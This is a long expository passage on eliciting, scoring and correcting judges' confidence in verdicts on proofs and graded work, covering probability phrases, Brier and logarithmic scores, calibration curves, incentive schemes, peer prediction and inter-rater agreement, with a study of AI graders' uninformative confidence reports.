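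The last meaning concerns what remains to be done. Suppose two referees each give a proof a 70% chance of being correct. One has read the whole proof and found a step she can't resolve. The other has read only the first half. He thinks reading the rest has a two-in-three chance of raising his estimate to 95% and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 20%. The weighted average of these is 70%, and if it were anything else, he should change his estimate now. Another day of his work would be much more useful than another day of hers, even though they report the same number.

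Similarly, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells intelligence analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change how uncertain their main judgements are. A referee can do the same by naming the next check worth making.

### Words for probabilities

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, which surprised the official because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on the phrase but not on what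 it meant.

Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. Colleagues whom he called "poets" resisted it, partly because they thought readers would ignore the definitions. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed how people used these phrases and found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about others. Official definitions also differ. The table below compares Kent's ranges with those of ODNI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

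| Phrase | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | not used |
| Very likely | not used | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |

A referee who is 85% sure of a verdict would have to call it "very likely" right under ODNI's definitions but only "likely" under the IPCC's.

Defining probability phrases helps only if readers use the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities they took such phrases to mean in sentences from IPCC reports. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the numerical range. If a phrase needs a number beside it anyway, the judge might as well report only the number. A number also makes the judge's record easier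 to check, because anyone scoring a phrase must first guess what number it stood for.

### Scales from 1 to 5 and reports in two parts

Many conference review forms ask reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On the form for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a 5 means the reviewer is absolutely certain, knows the related work very well and has checked the details carefully, while a 1 means the review is an educated guess. This scale combines certainty, expertise and effort, which do not always go together. A specialist who skims a paper in her own field and a newcomer who checks every line may both choose 3.

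A numbered confidence scale is quick to use and can help an editor decide whose report to read first. But a 4 doesn't stand for any particular chance of being right, so nobody can tell whether a reviewer who often chooses 4 is overconfident. An organiser who knows the correct answers for some papers could work out how often verdicts marked 4 are right, but the result might differ for each reviewer.

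Another approach is to report probability and evidence separately. The IPCC has one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. *Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the confidence scale is qualitative and reflects the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts. This distinction seems right, but it has been hard to maintain. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three special IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. It also found that the use of confidence terms had kept growing. Authors may prefer these terms because they are harder to prove wrong.

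US intelligence agencies have had the same problem. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confused the two. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. Its guidelines defined fourteen terms for probability, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell from this wording whether the NSA thought the claim less likely, or equally likely but based on weaker evidence.

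The National Intelligence University's paper concludes that years of revised guidance had not ended the confusion, partly because the same facts, such as the quality of a source, affect both the probability and the confidence level. A referee can avoid much of this confusion by replacing the confidence level with a list of what they checked. For example, "read the code but did not run it" is less open to interpretation than "high confidence" or "moderate confidence".

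### The charge of false precision

Critics object that numerical probabilities suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Friedman and colleagues cite a question from a textbook on intelligence about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

They tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions in world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. If the fine distinctions were meaningless, rounding the forecasts should not have made them less accurate. The researchers divided the probability scale into ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. With three equal ranges, for example, 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. They then measured how much this increased the forecasts' squared error. The table gives the median increase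 across questions.

| Forecasters | Seven ODNI phrases | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of each year's participants. Their percentages are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. But even the untrained forecasters lost accuracy, so their distinctions carried some information.

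Using seven phrases with fixed ranges reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most groups, so the main argument against such phrases is that people misunderstand them. Reducing a judgement to high, moderate or low loses more accuracy. Kent first tried eleven phrases and abandoned them because the distinctions seemed "unjustifiably sharp", but Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels.

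Fine distinctions were most useful near 0% and 100%, but only for the best forecasters. When the researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges, rounding raised the superforecasters' median error by 32% in the two outermost ranges and by 1% in the middle one. For participants as a whole, rounding the extreme forecasts slightly reduced the median error. A judge should therefore have a good record before anyone relies on the difference between 95% and 99%. In the middle of the scale, steps of 5 or 10 points are probably precise enough, and about three-quarters of the forecasts were already multiples of five.

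The study has limits as a guide to refereeing. The participants were volunteers who predicted events about eleven weeks ahead on average, whereas a proof is already right or wrong. All of them answered in numbers, so the study did not compare people who used numbers with people who used words. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability could make finer distinctions, which suggests that judges can learn the skill. Education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy.

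### Why the base rate matters

A judge's accuracy can differ from the chance that a particular verdict is right. In the earlier Erdős example, the judge was right 90% of the time on both correct and flawed solutions. Because only 10% of the solutions were correct, one that passed had only a 50% chance of being correct.

The same judge's fail verdicts are much more reliable. Out of 1,000 proofs, the judge fails 820, and 810 of those verdicts (about 99%) are right. A judge who writes 90% beside every verdict is far too confident about the passes and too cautious about the fails.

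A *likelihood ratio* expresses the strength of the judge's evidence separately from the base rate. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Forensic scientists use it to report how strongly their findings support one explanation over another. Suppose glass on a suspect's coat matches a broken window. A match is almost certain if the glass came from that window, and has a 1 in 100 chance if it came from elsewhere. The scientist reports a likelihood ratio of about 100 and leaves the probability of guilt to the court, which has the other evidence.

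For the judge above, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying the odds before the verdict by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio.

A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 gives even odds, or 50%. With the same judge, a proof that passes has a 90% chance of being correct if half of the proofs are correct, but only about an 8% chance if 1% are.

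This format suits an organiser who knows the base rate better than the judges do. But judges would struggle to estimate the ratio for a prose proof. Forensic scientists can measure how common a type of glass is, but nobody has catalogued how often correct proofs leave a referee with a particular doubt. Organisers can estimate an average ratio for each judge from seeded items, though only if these are about as hard as the real ones.

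A simple probability is easier for a judge to give, but the judge should state the base rate it assumes. Otherwise an organiser may count the base rate twice. For example, if the base rate is 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a judge who has already allowed for it might report 50%. If the organiser then multiplies those even odds by 1/9, the 50% wrongly becomes 10%.

### Inconclusive verdicts

Forensic examiners can call a comparison inconclusive when the marks are not enough to tell whether two items share a source, but First Proof's referees had no such option.

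A judge who learns nothing from a proof about whether it is correct should report the base rate, rather than 50% to mean "I don't know". The likelihood ratio is 1, so if one proof in ten is correct, the probability stays at 10%. But an inconclusive verdict can itself be evidence. Suppose a judge gives that verdict to 10% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones, perhaps because muddled arguments are harder to follow. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, and the chance that such a proof is correct falls from 10% to about 4%.

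So even when the verdict is inconclusive, the judge should give the probability that the work is correct. The judge should also say why the verdict is inconclusive. A referee who ran out of time can finish later or hand the proof to someone else, but one who found that a step depends on an unpublished result cannot get further without that result.

The option to answer "inconclusive" can make a judge's record look better than it is. Suppose a judge calls 40 of 100 proofs inconclusive and is right about 57 of the other 60. The judge can claim 95% accuracy, but only 57 of the 100 proofs received a correct pass or fail. Organisers should publish both figures and check whether the inconclusive verdicts fall mostly on the hard cases.

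### When to ask

Judges should record a probability with their first verdict, before they hear from anyone else. The single figure published for the Kepler panel, for example, does not show whether the twelve referees had reached similar numbers on their own.

The organiser should ask the judges for their confidence again after they have read one another's reports, and keep both answers, because the final numbers alone would not show how the judges reached them. Suppose three referees first give a proof an 80%, 80% and 20% chance of being correct. If the third then shows the other two a false step and they drop to 5%, they have learned something real from the discussion. If all three settle on 60% and nobody gives a new reason, they have probably just compromised.

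### A sample report

Referees normally take some things on trust. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* discusses how mathematicians rely on results without checking the details of their proofs. This is unavoidable, but the reader of a verdict needs to know where it happened. Here is what a report on an imaginary 22-page proof by an AI system might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
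| Claim | The proof establishes Theorem 1 as stated. A gap is fatal if its repair would need a second review. |
| Verdict | Pass |
| Probability that the verdict is right | 85%, given that about 30% of earlier proofs from this source were correct |
| Checked line by line | Sections 1 to 4, including the main lemma |
| Checked in part | The computer search in Section 5. The referee read the code and re-ran 40 of its 412 cases. |
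| Taken on trust | A published theorem used in Section 4. The referee confirmed its wording but did not read its proof. |
| Quality of writing | Poor. Section 2 is hard to follow. This did not affect the verdict. |
| Most useful next check | Re-running the other 372 cases, which would take about two hours |
| Contact with other judges | None before this estimate |
| Second estimate | 60%, after another referee questioned whether the published theorem covers graphs with loops |

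The referee reached 85% by considering separately the ways the verdict could be wrong. She gave a 97% chance that she had missed no fatal error in the parts she read, a 95% chance that the published theorem is true and applies here, and a 93% chance that the computer search is right. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93, or about 86%, which she rounded to 85%.

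The organiser can also use this breakdown to estimate how much another check would help. If the remaining cases had all come out as the proof requires, and this had removed her doubts about the search, her first estimate would have risen to about 92%. Two hours of computing might then be a better use of resources than a second full review. Her second estimate is lower because she now gives the published theorem only about a two-in-three chance of applying. The organiser can ask a specialist whether it applies, and the specialist would not need to read the other 21 pages.

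## Scoring confidence and checking calibration

The referee in the sample report was 85% sure of her verdict. If the proof later turns out to be wrong, her estimate may still have been reasonable, since she expected about one in seven such verdicts to be wrong. Judging her estimates requires many verdicts and a rule that gives each estimate a numerical score based on the outcome.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

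Let p be the judge's stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)² over all verdicts, and lower is better. A verdict at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier's 1950 paper with the first attempt to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

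The *logarithmic score* is −ln p for a right verdict and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. At 90% confidence these come to about 0.11 and 2.30.

Both scores are proper. If a judge believes her verdict has probability q of being right but reports p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

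The table shows the expected scores of a judge who is right 70% of the time and always reports the same confidence.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

This judge's reports of 90% do as well as saying 50% every time under the Brier score, but worse under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is, so the choice of score matters. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

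The logarithmic score suits cases where a confident mistake is disastrous, such as when nobody will recheck a proof that a referee has passed at 99.9% confidence. If that verdict is wrong, its penalty is about ten times that of a 50% report under the logarithmic score, but about four times under the Brier score. However, a single wrong verdict at 100% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, so the judge's average can never recover. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) prefer the Brier score in practice in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, a study of ways for weaker judges to supervise more capable AI systems.

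Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the judge who is right 70% of the time would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she could lower her expected penalty by exaggerating her confidence.

Scores also depend on the difficulty of the work. An honest, perfectly calibrated judge expects a Brier score of about 0.05 when right 95% of the time on easy proofs, but 0.21 when right 70% of the time on hard ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same cases. Meteorologists adjust for difficulty with *skill scores*, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast. Skill scores are generally not proper, though with the Brier score the gain from misreporting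 confidence shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. A referee who judges only four proofs should therefore get the plain score, with the reference score printed beside it.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judge who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is well calibrated, but these reports don't help an organiser decide which verdicts to recheck. That requires *discrimination*, which means giving higher confidence to right verdicts than to wrong ones.

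In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that measure these qualities separately. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Put the verdicts into groups by stated confidence. Group k contains n_k of the N verdicts, all at confidence P_k, and a share f_k of them are right. The share of all verdicts that are right is f. Then

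Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

where

- miscalibration is the sum over groups of (n_k/N)(f_k − P_k)²;
- discrimination is the sum over groups of (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²;
- uncertainty is f(1 − f).

Murphy's own names for the first two are reliability and resolution, but his reliability has nothing to do with agreement between judges.

The four judges in the next table each gave 100 verdicts and got 70 right. Judges C and D each gave 50 doubtful verdicts, with 25 right, and 50 firmer ones, with 45 right.

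| Judge | Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 90% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 |
| B | Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| C | 50% if doubtful, 90% if firm | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| D | 80% if doubtful, 99% if firm | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.219 |

D is badly overconfident and scores slightly worse than B, but D's reports are more useful to an organiser with time to recheck 50 verdicts. Rechecking D's doubtful group would catch 25 of the 30 errors, while rechecking 50 of B's verdicts at random would catch about 15. The organiser can also correct D's numbers afterwards, but no correction to B's numbers would show which verdicts are doubtful. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) calls someone like B a "base rate judge".

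The split also depends on which event the probabilities describe. Suppose half the proofs in a set are correct, and a judge passes half of them. She is 70% confident in every verdict and right 70% of the time. If the event is "the verdict is right", her discrimination is 0. If the event is "the proof is correct", she gives 70% to the proofs she passes and 30% to those she fails, and her discrimination is 0.04. Her Brier score is 0.21 either way. She can partly tell correct proofs from flawed ones, but she can't tell which of her verdicts are right. Anyone who publishes the split should therefore say which event they used.

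### How little data a calibration curve rests on

A *calibration curve* plots the share of correct verdicts against stated confidence. With unlimited data, a calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal, but real curves are often based on very few verdicts.

If a judge gives 20 verdicts at 80% confidence, the standard error of the share that prove right is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 18 points. A perfectly calibrated judge could, by chance, get 13 of the 20 right and look overconfident, or get 19 right and look too cautious. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 verdicts at 80% confidence alone.

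The margin of 18 points is approximate because it assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. If all 20 verdicts were right, the same formula would give a margin of zero, even though 20 verdicts are too few to show that the judge is never wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for small tests and finds other standard methods much more reliable. One of these, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 84% to 100% for 20 right out of 20, and 58% to 92% for 16 out of 20.

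First Proof's second batch needed between 78 and 117 referee reports. If each had included a confidence level, spread evenly over five levels, each point on the calibration curve would have rested on about 20 verdicts. Getting that many would have meant pooling thirty referees, so overconfident and underconfident ones could have cancelled out. The margin of error would also have been wider than the number of verdicts suggests, because reports on the same solution are not independent. Three or four reports per referee would have been too few for individual curves.

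A plot should therefore show how far chance alone could move the curve. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes two kinds of band that do this: a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows where a calibrated judge's curve would probably fall, and a confidence band around the observed curve. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses 90% consistency bands and treats any part of the curve outside the band as a sign of more than chance. Its method assumes only that the share of right verdicts does not fall as stated confidence rises, which avoids having to choose how to group the reports, a choice that can change how the curve looks.

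With few verdicts, Murphy's split is unreliable too. In the extreme case, a judge never states the same confidence twice, so every group contains one verdict and its share of right verdicts is 0% or 100%. The formulas then imply that perfect correction would reduce the judge's Brier score to zero, which is absurd. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds a milder form of the same bias, in which splitting a sample score overestimates how much correction could achieve. A small sample is usually enough to compare average scores roughly, but not to explain why one judge's score is better.

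### Paying for honest reports

A proper score encourages honesty only if converting it into a reward preserves the judge's incentives. Waghmare and Ziegel show that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, leaves the incentives unchanged. For each verdict, an organiser could therefore pay $10 minus $10 times the Brier score. A prize for the best score among thirty judges would not work, because a judge who reports extreme probabilities and gets lucky will often beat one who reports honestly.

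Even the straightforward payment relies on judges caring only about their average earnings. A report of 50% earns $7.50 whatever happens, while a report of 90% earns either $9.90 or $1.90. A judge who dislikes risk may therefore report a confidence closer to 50% than her true confidence.

Economists designed the *binarized scoring rule* to remove this problem. The score determines the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than how much money the judge receives. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

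Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do so. Students at the University of Pittsburgh had to report the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one. The experimenters told them this probability, so for the first guess in each round they only had to repeat it. A student who knew the probability was 80% and reported it had a 96% chance of winning the $8 prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% instead changed these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

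When the screen showed these chances, 41.5% of reports were false. When students were told only that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7% were false. The difference was larger for probabilities other than 50%, where 52.8% of reports were false with the numbers shown and 20.3% without them. When students saw the numbers, their false reports tended to move towards 50%. Students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Some participants explained afterwards that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

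In another group, students learned their chances only from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.1% by the last two rounds. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning helped somewhat, but students who had it still misreported more often than those who never saw the numbers.

Misreporting also cost judges very little. Reporting 70% instead of an honest 80% lowered the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. The loss was small because the Brier score is nearly flat near the honest answer, so small payments give judges little reason to be precise.

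A pull towards 50% could hide overconfidence. If a judge is 95% confident, reports 85% to be safe and is right 85% of the time, her calibration curve looks perfect even though she is overconfident. Danz and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. When participants weren't shown the numbers, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, but the gap disappeared from the reports when they were.

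A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage honest reports. Still, earlier experiments cited in the 2022 paper found that paid reports were better than unpaid ones, so this is not a reason to stop paying judges. Organisers should probably tell judges that honesty pays best and offer the formula on request. In the experiment, only one of the 60 students without the numbers asked for it. But those students only had to repeat a number from a screen, which is much simpler than judging a proof, and referees with vaguer beliefs may be easier to sway.

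### Scoring without the truth

Computing any of these scores requires y, which records whether the verdict was right. A program can't supply y here, because a judge is needed only where automatic checks fall short.

**Seeded items** provide known answers for part of the work. Using them to check calibration assumes that those answers are right, that judges cannot recognise the seeded items, and that these items are about as hard as the rest. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A flaw planted by reversing an inequality is probably easier to find than one a writer overlooked in a long argument, so judges will look better calibrated than they are. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well on tests like their own benchmark may work only where the truth is available.

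If the people who labelled the seeded items make an error that judges also make, any judge who avoids it gets a worse score. Experts wrongly marked five Hard2Verify solutions as correct, and a judge who rejected one of them with 95% confidence would have received a Brier score of 0.90 instead of 0.0025. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing seeded items whose labels do not depend on a human reader, such as a prose version of a proof that Lean has checked, or a proof of a claim with a known counterexample.

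**Waiting for later resolution** works well in forecasting, where the outcome becomes known by a set date, as it did for every question in the world politics tournament that supplied Merkle and Hartman's data. Proofs have no such date. The Kepler referees waited more than a decade for the formal proof, and even that did not settle whether the original text was sound. The wait in mathematics may now become much shorter, since AI agents can formalise very long proofs in weeks, but legal and medical advice has no equivalent to formalisation.

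The method also assumes that resolved cases are typical. Suppose a judge passes 100 proofs at 90% confidence, and 20 of them are wrong. If later readers expose only 10 of the wrong ones and everyone counts the rest as right, the judge appears to be right 90% of the time. Shared errors make this worse, because when every referee passes a proof, few people have a reason to look again.

**Scoring against a panel** treats the majority verdict of other judges as the truth. It assumes that the panel is more accurate than the judge and that its errors are unrelated to hers. It also gives her an incentive to predict the panel's verdict instead of reporting her own view. Suppose she is 95% sure that a proof contains a subtle error but thinks there is an 80% chance that the panel will miss it and pass the proof. If she honestly gives the proof a 5% chance of being correct, she expects a Brier score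 of 0.72 against the panel's verdict, where lower is better. If she reports 80%, she expects 0.16. This method therefore penalises honest reports from judges who notice errors that the panel is likely to miss, which are the reports the organiser needs most.

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI judges share errors. Three models from different companies marked 608 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three erred in the same direction from the human mark on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. The models agreed with one another most at the university where they were least accurate. A panel of these models would have given good scores to any other model with the same bias.

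In **peer prediction**, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organiser uses one judge's report to predict what a second judge will report, and gives the first judge a proper score for that prediction. This avoids rewarding simple agreement.

For example, suppose 10% of proofs are correct, and two judges, Ann and Ben, each give the right report on 80% of the correct proofs and 80% of the flawed ones. Ann reads a proof and finds no error. Because correct proofs are so rare, the proof has only a 31% chance of being correct, and there is only a 38% chance that Ben will also report no error. If the organiser paid Ann for agreeing with Ben, she would do better to report an error.

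Under peer prediction, the organiser uses Ann's report to predict whether Ben will report "no error". The predicted probability is 38% if Ann reports "no error" and 22% if she reports "error". When Ann has found no error, her expected Brier score is 0.237 if she reports honestly and 0.265 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, so honesty is her best choice if Ben is honest too.

This assumes that the organiser knows the base rate and both judges' accuracy, and that the judges accept the same figures. The judges could also collude. If both report an error in every proof without reading any, each gets a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than the 0.19 they would average by working honestly. If Ann and Ben learned the same false lemma, each correctly predicts that the other will accept it, so both score well on a proof that depends on it.

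**The Bayesian truth serum**, published by Dražen Prelec of MIT in 2004, asks each judge for a verdict and for a prediction of how many others will give each verdict. It rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted. The main part of a judge's score is

ln(actual share giving this verdict / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

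Suppose 40% of a large group of referees fail a proof, but on average they predicted that 20% would. Each referee who failed it gets ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69 points, and each who passed it gets ln(0.60/0.80), or −0.29. It makes sense for the minority to score higher, because a referee who has found a subtle error knows that many others will miss it, while those who missed it expect few to fail the proof.

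Prelec's method does not require the organiser to know the base rate, but it assumes that judges start from common beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others will think. It also needs many judges, because with three referees the actual share can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1, which is too coarse to compare with a prediction. The method can uncover what only a few judges know, but it cannot detect an error that every referee shares. In that case, all of them pass the proof and predict that the others will too, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

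Peer prediction and the truth serum therefore make more sense for opinions, where no better standard exists, than for proofs. For proofs, mixing in a few items whose answers are securely known is probably more useful than an elaborate payment scheme, because these items can show that the whole panel is wrong.

### Correcting reports from a judge's record

Once an organiser has a record of scored verdicts, the simplest correction is to replace each stated confidence with the share of past verdicts at that level that were correct. For judge D, 80% becomes 50% and 99% becomes 90%. Siegert shows that this improves the Brier score on those past verdicts by exactly the miscalibration term, so D's score falls from 0.219 to 0.170, the same as C's. After the same correction, A's reports match B's, with a score of 0.21, and still don't distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

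With a short record, this replacement overcorrects. If a judge got 14 of 20 verdicts right at 90% confidence, their true accuracy at that confidence could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. One cautious approach is to count the stated confidence as a number of earlier verdicts. Treating 90% as 20 verdicts with 18 right gives a corrected figure of (18 + 14)/(20 + 20), or 80%. Siegert mentions another way to avoid over-fitting, logistic regression, which fits one smooth curve to the whole record. The organiser should test any correction on verdicts that were not used to fit it.

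A correction also holds only for work of similar difficulty with a similar base rate. Judges may also change their reports in response to it. For example, a referee who learns that the organiser reads her 90% as 70% may start writing 97%. The organiser can discourage this by paying her according to the score of her original report and using the corrected number only for decisions.

Corsi and colleagues tested this kind of correction on marks rather than confidence. They fitted corrections on 153 assignments and applied them unchanged to the other 608. Claude Opus 4.6 had marked too low on average, and adding 3.9 points to each of its marks cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. All the models also compressed their marks, so that a 10-point difference between two assignments became a difference of about 3 points, but stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised its average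 error to 7.6 because it magnified the mistakes along with the real differences.

### AI judges that report their confidence

Corsi and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, with every mark. They collected about 4,100 confidence scores per model, using 27 versions of the instructions on the 153 assignments, and compared the scores with the size of the model's errors. If the scores were informative, they would have a clear negative correlation with error size.

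| Model | Average confidence | Standard deviation | Most common value | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 5.4 | 62 (56% of reports) | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 3.1 | 78 (39%) | 0.113 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 3.0 | 85 (47%) | 0.049 |

Each model reported nearly the same confidence every time. The small variations were useless or, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, slightly misleading, since those two made slightly larger errors when they reported more confidence. Gemini and Claude had similar average errors on the other 608 assignments, 7.2 and 7.4 points, but someone who compared Gemini's confidence of 88 with Claude's 60 might have trusted Gemini far more. Corsi and colleagues excluded the confidence reports from the rest of their analysis.

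Recalibration cannot fix such reports, because they barely distinguish correct judgements from incorrect ones. At best, an organiser could replace them all with the model's average accuracy. Asking the same model again does not help either. When the models marked 165 assignments five times each, Claude gave the same degree class every time for 98% of them and Gemini for 99%, although both were often far from the human mark.

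The study is limited because it measured errors in marks out of 100 rather than wrong verdicts, and it did not tell the models what a confidence of 60 should mean. Human markers also disagree, so some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the human mark. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones may report their confidence better. An organiser can test this by running the same check on assignments or proofs with known answers before using an AI judge's confidence to decide which verdicts people review.

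## Measuring agreement between judges

When nobody knows the right answers, organisers often check whether judges agree. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. But two judges who pass everything without reading it agree 100% of the time, so most researchers also correct for the agreement expected by chance.

### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence problem

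*Cohen's kappa* compares the raw agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

C is calculated as if the judges kept their usual pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. If each passes 94% of outputs, they both pass an output with probability 0.94² and both fail it with probability 0.06², so C is about 89%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It suits two judges who both judge every output using unordered categories.

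The table compares two sets of 100 outputs. In each set the judges split on eight, four in each direction.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Split | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 89% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Fail verdicts that the other judge matched | 33% | 92% |

Kappa is low in Set 1 because almost everything passes, so the judges can't agree much more often than they would by chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* models two equally accurate evaluators and finds that the paradox becomes evident once the more common category covers over 60% of cases.

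The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, *AC1*. It uses the same formula as kappa, but for pass-or-fail verdicts it sets C to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. With more categories, C is the sum of each category's q(1 − q), divided by one less than the number of categories. In Set 1, C falls to 11% and AC1 is 0.91. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet reasoned that chance agreement should never exceed 50%, whereas kappa lets it approach 100%.

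AC1 also has a serious weakness. Two judges who each pass 94% of outputs at random, without reading them, agree 89% of the time. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.87. Kappa's low value in Set 1 also reflects real disagreement about which outputs fail. The judges gave 12 fail verdicts between them, and only four of these matched a fail verdict from the other judge. That is poor agreement if the purpose is to catch bad outputs, but acceptable if it is to confirm that most outputs are good. Organisers should publish all the counts so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

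### Why "0.6 is good" misleads

Many papers describe their kappa with labels that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary.

The same judges can receive different agreement labels on different material, because kappa depends on the share of outputs that are correct. If two judges are each right 95% of the time and make errors independently, their kappa is 0.81 when half the outputs are correct and 0.45 when 95% are. Under a rule that requires a kappa of at least 0.6, they would pass in the first case and fail in the second, although they are equally accurate in both.

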